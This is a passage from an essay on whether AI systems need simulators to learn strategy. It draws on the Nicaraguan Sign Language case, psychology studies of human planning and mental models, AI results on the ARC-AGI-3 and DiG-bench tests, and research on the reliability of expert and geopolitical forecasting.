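Governments learned much more by watching how their rivals won and lost. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that competition pushes states to imitate the most successful among them. After Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871, several countries set up general staffs on the Prussian model. Some of the imitation was less useful, such as the Prussian-style spiked dress helmets that the United States Army gave its infantry in 1881.

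### Byrnes and a reader on what a brain needs

Byrnes wrote that if neuroscientists had a correct and complete theory of the cortex, simulations based on it could do everything the cortex does, including science and running companies. A reader objected that even the right algorithm would need a rich environment and people to imitate, because a human brain is of little use without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults. The reader knew of brilliant people with hardly any schooling, but of none who had grown up without human contact.

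Byrnes answered that bright, energetic people with access to a library will teach themselves mathematics or programming to expert level and beyond. The reader pointed out that other people had written the books. Byrnes then softened his claim to say that a complete theory *could* lead to such simulations, given a suitable environment.

Byrnes still thought a suitable environment would be easy to provide. His minimal version was a few existing virtual worlds where the AI could move about and stack blocks, and free access to the whole internet, especially YouTube. Including the internet is a bigger concession than he seems to think, because it contains much of what earlier generations learned. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* raised the same issue about his example of people founding billion-dollar companies "from scratch", asking whether the work of building up the knowledge and institutions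 that such founders rely on should count too.

The first reader also thought that humans had developed language over centuries or millennia, so an AI might need a comparable amount of experience to do the same. Byrnes replied that children can create a grammatical language without ever having encountered one, as they did in Nicaragua.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another and communicated with their families through improvised gestures. In 1977 a special school in Managua took in about 50 deaf children, and a vocational school for adolescents followed a few years later. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, with little success. Among themselves, the pupils combined their gestures into a shared system. *The Invention of Nicaraguan Sign Language* (Blunden, 2014) recounts that linguists were stunned by reports that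 children who started with no language had created one without adults' help.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek studied how Nicaraguan Sign Language had developed in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004). They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear gestured as they spoke, and showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. The earliest deaf pupils mostly did the same. Deaf people who had joined the signing community as young children from the mid-1980s onwards usually made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Signers can recombine separate signs to describe new events, as speakers do with words.

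This supports Byrnes's claim about speed, since the change took years rather than millennia. It is weaker evidence that a brain can manage without people to imitate, because the younger children learned from the older pupils' signs, although they made those signs more systematic. The linguist Daniel Everett cautions that new sign languages start out simple and often need at least three generations to become about as complex as older ones. Deaf children who grow up alone in hearing families invent gestures with some structure, but not a full language.

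In a comment included in *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* (2019), Peter Gerdes says that inventing a language on purpose is hard because a good one results from many small changes by people with different interests who use it every day. If strategy develops in a similar way, a community of learners might discover things that a single brilliant planner would miss.

The Nicaraguan case also bears on strategy. *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) tested whether signers could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do, as anyone planning a deception must. Adults who had learned an early form of the language had few signs for thinking and knowing, and did badly on the test. Over the next two years, some learned more of these signs and their results improved. The groups were small, but the adults' decades of social experience had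 not been enough, and they seem to have needed words that other people had developed.

Byrnes challenged anyone who doubted his example to get grammatical language from a language model that had never seen any. A reader replied by citing a 2017 experiment in which Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put artificial agents into a shared virtual world. The agents developed strings of symbols to direct one another to particular places, so artificial networks can produce a simple language without human examples. But the agents practised in a simulator, with an exact reward for reaching their goals, and the children in Managua had neither.

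### Training without a simulator

Neither evolution nor history could be reset. The Roman general Regulus, for example, could not go back and offer Carthage better terms. The rules also kept changing, as when gunpowder made high castle walls a liability. The rewards were noisy, since good generals sometimes lost battles and useful genes sometimes died out by chance. Humans still learned some strategy under these conditions, so critics who call evolution and history training concede that a learner can acquire strategy without a simulator.

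People who think AI needs simulators to learn strategy can still argue that learning without them takes too long. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and states have been fighting one another for thousands. No company could repeat either process in the open world, so developers may need simulators in practice even though humans learned strategy without them.

Evolution and history had partial substitutes for AlphaZero's other advantages. Rivals adapted to one another and improved together, as they do in self-play. Many societies also tried different methods at the same time, so one that lost a useful practice could sometimes recover it from another, which is about as close as a society can come to restoring a saved position. The Polar Inuit, for example, regained their kayaks from the Baffin Islanders.

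The first learners did most of the trial and error. Their successors need only the results, and a good part of what people learned about war and politics is written down.

### What a language model can and cannot read

Someone reading eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 4,000 times as much. No general or diplomat has had access to so much of the written record.

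That record favours the winners. Two Greek writers, Sosylus and Silenus, accompanied Hannibal on his campaigns against Rome and wrote histories of them, but only fragments survive. Most of what we know about Hannibal comes from Polybius and Livy, who wrote from Rome's side after it had won. A language model can learn much more about how Hannibal's victories looked to the Romans than about how he planned them.

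Governments also hide what they did. For years, official accounts of the Cuban missile crisis left out President Kennedy's private promise to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, was published in 1969, after his death, and its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had obscured the deal. Until then, readers had good reason to conclude that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down. The training data for a model today includes both versions, and the false one still appears in many older books.

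Other lessons are never written down. Officials settle many quarrels quietly, and historians write far more about the ones that end in war. An experienced negotiator may recognize a bluff but be unable to explain how.

Reading about a mistake also differs from suffering for it. A government that adopted a bad doctrine could lose its army, and its neighbours would notice. Pretraining teaches a model to predict foolish war plans in the same way as sound ones. The model can learn which plan was better only if the texts also record what happened next and the writers understood why.

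## How people plan with mental models

A general who has read everything about Hannibal still has to decide what to do about the army in front of him, which no book describes. People often start by using a simplified inner model to imagine how a situation would unfold under different actions, which psychologists call mental simulation. If people do this well, the claim that humans succeeded at strategy without simulators needs restating, because they would have had a kind of simulator, one they built themselves and that was often wrong. The implications for AI depend on how good that inner simulator is and whether a machine can build one too.

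### Habit and planning in the two-step task

People often repeat whatever worked before, as when a commuter takes the usual road. An observer can't easily distinguish this from model-based planning, because both usually lead to the same action. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a gambling game in which the two lead to different actions (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

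Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while B usually led to blue. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly, so players had to keep learning.

Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen despite having only a 30% chance of doing so, chooses a symbol there and wins. Someone acting from habit will pick A again because it ended in a reward. A planner will value the blue screen more and lean towards B, which leads there 70% of the time. If the planner's estimate of the blue screen rises by 10 cents, A becomes worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 cents more and B becomes worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 cents more. Only a person with some inner model of which choices lead to which screens would lean towards B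 after winning with A.

The players did some of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if they had reached the winning screen by the unlikely route. Daw and colleagues described each player's choices with a weighted average

V = w × V_plan + (1 − w) × V_habit

and found a median w of 0.39. Planning had a clear effect in 10 of the 17 players, and habit in 14.

The 39% probably depends on how much the game rewarded planning, since people who gain almost nothing by planning have good reason not to do it. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave players little incentive to plan, and that a later version increased the payoff for doing so.

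### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied longer plans using a game similar to noughts and crosses. Players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board, and the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model follows promising lines of play, drops poor ones and sometimes overlooks part of the board, as people do.

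The model matched people best when it searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. This probably overstates how much people plan, because the model works out later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice has settled. Letting it stop earlier lowered the estimated depth.

With practice over five sessions, 30 players learned to plan about one move further ahead and gained 90 Elo points. Deeper planning accounted for an estimated 36 of those points, and fewer lapses of attention accounted for 46. Giving players more time per move also made them plan more deeply, but they overlooked more and played no better.

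People plan much less when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports studies with more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players. In one study, 238 people read the rules and estimated how the games would turn out, without playing them. The researchers' model of a novice looks only one move ahead and simulates about six complete games. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65%. The estimates were also fairly sensible. In the 78 games for which the researchers could compute the correct answer, that answer accounted for 62% of the variation in people's estimates.

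Those imagined games are self-play on a small scale, since one person chooses the moves for both sides. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, whereas these novices seem to have formed a reasonable first impression after imagining about six games. But judging a game's fairness is much easier than playing it well, and the researchers had told people the rules.

People can plan further ahead when they have to. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, players collected gems in puzzles that required them to plan one to eight steps ahead, and their first plans generally matched the depth each puzzle required.

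### Stopping at a loss

Planning quickly becomes harder as people look further ahead. With two options at every step, there are 8 possible routes over three steps and 256 over eight. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a problem of this kind. The volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, gaining or losing points with each move, and had to plan two to eight moves at a time. They saved effort by dropping a route from consideration as soon as they came to a large loss.

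For one group this did no harm, because an equally good route always avoided the large loss. In another group, the large loss was 70 points and was followed by a gain of 140, so players did better to accept the loss. They did so in short problems but tended to miss the opportunity when it came late in a long one.

In the model that Huys and colleagues propose, a person who meets a large loss stops looking further with probability γ and counts everything beyond it as zero. Ignoring other reasons for stopping, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 then seems to be worth

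−70 + (1 − γ) × 140

on average. If γ is more than one half, the route looks like a losing one, although it actually gains 70 points. The best version of the model predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model of someone who looks all the way to the end. The volunteers also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this did not explain the pattern.

A strategist with this habit would miss plans that start with a painful sacrifice. Barak and Edelman thought an AI would have to find such plans to beat a firm led by a human, so this human blind spot may give an AI some advantage. But people can overcome it. In September 1812 the Russian commander Mikhail Kutuzov gave up Moscow without a second battle, against the advice of several of his generals, to preserve his army. Napoleon held the city for five weeks and lost most of his army on the way home.

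### Leaving things out

People often plan with only part of a problem in mind, whereas chess programs work from the whole board. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, compare people's simplified view to a map, which is useful because it omits most of the landscape. They asked 161 people to steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After each maze, the players rated how aware they had been of every obstacle.

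Ho and colleagues suppose that a person first picks a simplified version c of the maze and then plans inside it. They give each version the value

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who believes the simplified version, U measures how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the simplified version. Leaving out an obstacle saves one unit of effort. That isn't worthwhile if the plan then runs into the obstacle and loses five steps, but it does no harm if the route goes elsewhere.

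The players were mostly aware of the obstacles that they should keep according to this formula. In a further experiment, they tended to remember obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered in choosing it. So people don't simply notice whatever is closest to their path.

Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good simplification. Seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 versions of each maze, and comparing them all would take more work than planning with the full maze. Simplifying is also harder in a political crisis than in a maze, where every obstacle is on the screen. The detail that matters in a crisis may be unknown to the planners, as the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba were to Kennedy's advisers.

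### How experts use imagination

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other experienced people decide under pressure. His recognition-primed decision model is one basis for Sotala's argument that AI could far surpass human planners. In this model, experts seldom compare options. For example, a fire commander who recognises a typical garage fire also knows a sensible goal, which cues to watch, what to expect the fire to do next and the usual response. If the fire behaves differently, the commander knows that something is wrong with the first impression.

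People use mental simulation when the situation is unfamiliar. A firefighter who has to lift someone out of an awkward spot may picture attaching a harness in one place, realise that it would put a dangerous force on the person's body, and picture attaching it somewhere else. Beginners have to reason everything out and often do badly anyway, because they don't know which details matter.

Recognition suggests actions, much as AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves, and mental simulation checks them, as AlphaZero's search does. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move in training, whereas a firefighter may run only two or three.

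People's mental simulations are also small. Klein found that they usually contain about three causal factors and six transitions from one state to the next. He suspected that the limit comes from working memory, which can hold only a little at once.

A mental simulation can be useful even with only a few factors. Klein asked experts to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, which began in 1990. One professor worked with three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months, from under 1% to perhaps 10%, as the government closed unproductive plants. Unemployment rose more slowly at first, because the government was less ruthless than it had promised, but it had reached about 12% by the end of 1991. Less sophisticated experts named only inflation and unemployment, could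 not build a simulation, and relied mostly on their political leanings.

Sotala infers that an AI with a larger working memory could do much better, since computer models already handle thousands of variables. The professor's mistake suggests a limit to this, because he misjudged the government's nerve, and more memory would not have corrected that. Adding factors also adds links to get right. Three factors form 3 pairs that might affect one another, ten form 45, and a thousand form almost half a million. An economist can estimate some of these links from monthly statistics. Someone modelling wars has far fewer cases to work from and would have to guess most of the links.

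### Doubts about a simulator in the head

Some cognitive scientists think that people understand moving objects by running something like the physics engine of a video game. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed this in 2013 to explain how people judge whether a stack of blocks will fall. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found evidence against it in *Broken Physics* (2020). They paused videos of physical scenes and asked people how likely it was that one event would follow, or that two events both would. People consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of its events alone.

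A ball can't be more likely to hit both a wall and a box than to hit the wall, and nobody counting the results of inner simulations should think it is. If the ball hits both in 30 imagined runs out of 100, it must hit the wall in at least 30.

In 2021 Ilona Bass and colleagues defended mental simulation by suggesting that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. Their model of this partial simulation reproduced the error well, and Ho and colleagues found something similar in the mazes. So the evidence counts against a complete simulator in the head, but a partial one remains plausible. People leave out parts of the scene even though they have watched things fall and collide all their lives, and they have much less practice with collapsing alliances.

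### Guessing what other people will guess

An opponent is harder to predict than a ball, because the opponent is also trying to predict you. Economists study this with a simple game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22. After k steps of this reasoning, the guess is

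50 × (2/3)ᵏ

which goes on to 15, 10 and eventually towards 0. If everyone chooses 0, nobody can gain by changing, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium.

Few people go that far. Rosemarie Nagel reported in 1995 that students guessed about 37 on average, with many choosing numbers near 33 or 22. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005, more than 19,000 people took part. The winning number was 21.6, so the average guess was 32.4, which is about one step by the formula. Readers of the *Financial Times* averaged about 19 in 1997, or between two and three steps. In a 2004 analysis of many different games, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found that people typically take about one and a half steps.

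A low estimate of k isn't always a sign of weak reasoning. A Danish reader who chose 22 may have seen that the logic leads to 0 and also known that most other readers would not follow it. Anyone who chose 0 lost to that reader, and so would a program trained by self-play, which would end up near 0 because copies of itself would keep undercutting one another. An exact simulator of the game's rules, which fit into one sentence, is of little use to a player unless it also models how *Politiken*'s readers choose their numbers.

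### Working out rules that nobody has explained

Players of the guessing game know its rules, but a newcomer to politics has to discover many of the rules while playing. Until recently, people were far better at this than machines. Pedro Tsividis and colleagues showed this in 2021 with 90 simple video games. People learned a new game within minutes, while the standard deep reinforcement learning programs of the time needed vastly more play. Tsividis and colleagues also built a program, EMPA, that learned about as fast as people did. It represented possible rules as short pieces of code, explored to find out which were true, and used the resulting model to plan. But its designers had given it a language for describing such games that already included objects, agents and collisions, so it had far fewer possible rules to search through than it would in the real world.

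The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a newer test that gives the player less help. It is a set of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a handful of keys, undo moves and sometimes click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what players learned in the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so blind trial and error does badly. The foundation's human testers could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

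That gap closed within six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The launch report had it using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the foundation revised five of its metrics afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores as they stood in December:

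| Model | Standard conditions | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from memory. Under standard conditions, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, like a person who forgets after every move why he made it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

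ARC Prize found that Astra also built models of the games, turning each unfamiliar one into a compact set of logical rules and using its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of such systems, accepts that Astra builds these symbolic models. He considers the robustness of this ability the key open question, and suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

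It isn't clear how much the models had practised on similar tasks before earning these scores. The foundation suspects that earlier models had trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its first two tests, partly because one of Google's models used the tests' colour code, which wasn't in the prompt. Developers could have done the same with games whose rules are hidden. If so, the models may have learned how to discover rules by practising in many other simulators, and someone who holds the training claim could still argue that simulators were necessary. Unlike AlphaZero, though, the models did not need a simulator of the particular game they were playing.

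DiG-bench, another test with hidden rules and goals, was still hard for AI models in August 2026. Clark's *Import AI 469* describes it as a collection of 70 text games in seven tiers of difficulty. At least one person had beaten every game. Only Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had any success on the hardest tier, with scores of about 0.2. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes both models, expected AI to match people on the test by mid-2027. The August results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and after what happened with ARC-AGI-3 they may already be too low. The human standard is also generous, because many players found the games difficult and a game counts as beatable if one person has beaten it.

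### What an inner model can replace

Mental simulation lets a planner return to a starting point and try a different option. Kennedy could imagine an air strike, then go back to the first day of the Cuban missile crisis and imagine a blockade instead. Planners can also practice this way without causing real harm, such as deaths in a war. These are two of the main benefits AlphaZero got from its simulator, and both people and recent AI models can provide them for themselves, even in settings they have never encountered.

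A mental model can't provide an independent check on a plan, because its predictions follow only from the planner's own beliefs. Its errors also compound. If each imagined step has a 90% chance of being right, every step is right in 81% of two-step plans, 53% of six-step plans and 12% of twenty-step plans. Searching deeply is of little use when the model is probably wrong by then, so people's short plans may be less of a failing than they seem next to a chess engine's. Compounding errors may also be why extra search soon stopped helping MuZero on Atari games.

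A planner can deal with this by taking one step, looking at the result and planning again. That works very well in ARC-AGI-3, where a mistaken belief wastes an action or two and the screen shows the result immediately. In politics the correction can arrive too late. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the means to strike Israel's air bases. The belief came partly from good secret sources and had fitted Egypt's behaviour for some time. But President Anwar Sadat had decided not to wait, and planned a limited attack to restart diplomacy. In the days before Egypt attacked on 6 October, the analysts saw Egyptian troops massing along the Suez Canal and concluded from their model of Egypt that this was an exercise.

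## Where expert judgment can be trusted, and whether war and politics qualify

The Israeli analysts who misread Egypt in 1973 were experienced and confident. Fire commanders are too, but they are usually right. If there is a way to tell in advance which experts to trust, it should also help show whether strategists learn from practice without a simulator or only become more confident.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, admired expert intuition, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgment. In the 1950s Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to map their disagreements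 and found that they agreed about most things.

### Regular cues and enough practice

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", by Kahneman and Klein, treats expert intuition as recognition, as does Klein's model of how firefighters make decisions. Recognition works only in a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable links between observable cues and outcomes. The expert must also have had enough practice to learn those links, with quick, clear feedback.

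Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of the cues they had used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders have far fewer reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it.

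People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early 20th-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he was usually right. But he was infecting them, because he checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. A government that expects an attack and mobilises against it may provoke the war it predicted, then conclude that its suspicions were sound.

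*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared professions. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and weather forecasters performed well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts performed badly. The successful professions mostly judged things rather than people's behaviour, faced similar tasks repeatedly, and found out whether they had been right.

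Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be reliable about unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal and that experts often can't tell where their competence ends. War and politics are therefore too broad for expert judgment in either to be trusted or rejected as a whole.

### Warfare, poker and the long term

Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting has, to a good approximation, zero validity. In the same list of conclusions, they name warfare and poker as settings that are both highly valid and very uncertain, where the best moves reliably improve the chance of success but don't guarantee it. People who cite Kahneman and Klein against political experts often leave out the conclusion about warfare.

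They don't elaborate on warfare, but a gambling example shows how validity and uncertainty can go together. A player who makes only even-money bets with a 55% chance of winning loses almost half of them, and nobody can predict which. Yet he has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

A company commander in battle is in a similar position. High ground, open fields and a tired enemy affect the odds in fairly consistent ways, and the result is clear within hours. A foreign minister judging how a war will change the region over ten years has few comparable cases to draw on, and will probably leave office before the answer is known.

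How far ahead a forecast extends matters separately from whether the question is tactical or strategic. The Israeli analysts faced a strategic question whose answer would be known within days. Tactical decisions with quick results can also go badly wrong when the situation is unfamiliar. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* had one of the most advanced systems in the navy but mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

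War may also contain regularities that no leader has enough practice to learn. Suppose a doctrine raises the chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%, a very large benefit. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that effect from luck by the usual statistical standard, an observer would need to see about 150 wars fought under the doctrine, more than all the wars between states in the Correlates of War list. So warfare can be a high-validity environment for people who fight many small engagements, but those who decide whether to go to war never get the practice that Kahneman and Klein require.

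### What Tetlock's experts could foresee

Kahneman and Klein relied on Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* for their verdict on long-term political forecasting. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The blogger Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts answered each question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Most questions were about events one, three or five years ahead, and the project took almost 20 years.

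The experts were overconfident, and they had trouble beating simple statistical rules, such as assuming that past rates of change would continue. Kahneman and Klein wrote that the experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers", and concluded that the forecasting task was impossible. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, in ways nobody could specify.

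That conclusion goes further than Tetlock's results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, argue that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts struggled to beat trained specialists from other fields, but the study did not show that random guessing would have matched them. Even if experts and newspaper readers had scored the same, it might only mean that both groups had failed to learn what they could have. The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recall that Tetlock had to promise them anonymity, so there were no public winners or losers.

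The 2024 paper scores some forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. The forecasts covered things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders run. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on topics where specialists had shown no short-term advantage.

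Forecasts like these don't require anyone to trace the course of events. An engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can say that a steep slope and shallow foundations raise the risk. If a country has a 1% chance of building a bomb in any given year, the chance that it does so within 25 years is

1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

The samples were small and the forecasters had to rush, so Tetlock and colleagues present the results mainly as a reason for better studies. But the advantage on nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with zero validity.

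### Scoring forecasts in a tournament

In 2011 a research agency of the American intelligence services began a forecasting tournament between five university groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers answered 199 questions. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could change their estimates as often as they liked.

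One question, posed in September 2011, was whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible answer. A forecaster who had stayed at 20% would have scored

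(0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28

for that day. If there had been no death, the same forecast would have scored 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% gives 0.5.

The score rewards honesty. If such clashes really happen in one period out of five, a forecast of 20% will average

0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32

whereas a flat "no" will average 0.40. On this question, though, trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31. The best forecasters had lowered their estimates as the quiet months went by, which was sensible but turned out badly.

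Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project put the 60 best forecasters, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. These were the average scores in the second year, depending on when people made their forecasts:

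| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters improved in their second year, when they should have fallen back towards the average if their first-year results had been luck. Some of the improvement came from hard work, as they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The project selected them and grouped them together at the same time, so it is hard to say how much selection and grouping each contributed. The benefit of training is better established. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments.

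So there was something about politics over a few months that amateurs could learn. The tournament also let forecasters see their own scores, which is feedback that politics usually lacks. But the experiment did not compare people who saw their scores with people who didn't, so we can't tell how much that feedback contributed.

### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Intelligence analysts were on Shanteau's list of poor performers, but few agencies had measured their analysts' accuracy. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Subject experts from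 outside the unit then determined what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had assigned a probability above 50% to something that happened or below 50% to something that did not.

Mandel and Barnes also split the average Brier score into three parts. They counted only the error for the event itself, so their numbers are half the size of those in the tournament:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

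The 0.240 is what the analysts would have scored by giving every event the same probability, the overall rate at which the events occurred. The 0.182 measures discrimination, which is how well they separated events that happened from events that didn't. Discrimination removed about three-quarters of the 0.240, compared with about a fifth for the best of Tetlock's experts. The 0.016 is calibration error. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events he calls 70% likely happen.

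Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence. The analysts would have been better calibrated if they had said 90% whenever they said 75%. Senior analysts were also better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, as one would expect if they were learning from experience.

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) warned against comparing these analysts directly with Tetlock's experts. Ninety-six percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and over half received perfect or nearly perfect scores, so the questions may have been easy. The analysts also had to defend their views to managers, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) studied a larger set of forecasts and again found very good calibration with too little confidence.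 It found no support for easy topics as the explanation.

A forecaster with a good average score may still have missed the event that mattered most. Tetlock and Mellers point out that an analyst who was wrong only once, about the start of a third world war, would have an excellent Brier score.

### Overconfidence about the present

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found a very different pattern among national security officials. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and made 63,130 judgments about how likely various statements were to be true.

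Statements they gave a 90% chance were true in fewer than 60% of cases, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, on the same scale as the Canadian figures, was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The statements they considered more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

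They also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions with two opposite versions, they added up to 110%.

Most of the questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, so the unpredictability of the future can't explain the mistakes on them. Friedman suspects that officials are overconfident partly because nobody scores their judgments. As a test, he had a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). About nine-tenths of the improvement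 came from greater caution, and the warned group still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

The officials answered a quick survey with little at stake, whereas managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. Friedman's results therefore describe first impressions more than finished advice. But leaders often act on first impressions. Friedman gives the example of the Bush administration, whose senior members assumed in 2003 that American troops could easily stabilise Iraq.

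### Unpredictable events or too little feedback

These studies leave two explanations for poor long-term judgment. One is that large events depend on too many small accidents for anyone to foresee. If so, an AI would gain little from better foresight, which is the ceiling claim. The other is that politics has learnable patterns, but people get too few clear results to learn them. In that case a better strategist is possible, though an AI would have to learn from the same few results.

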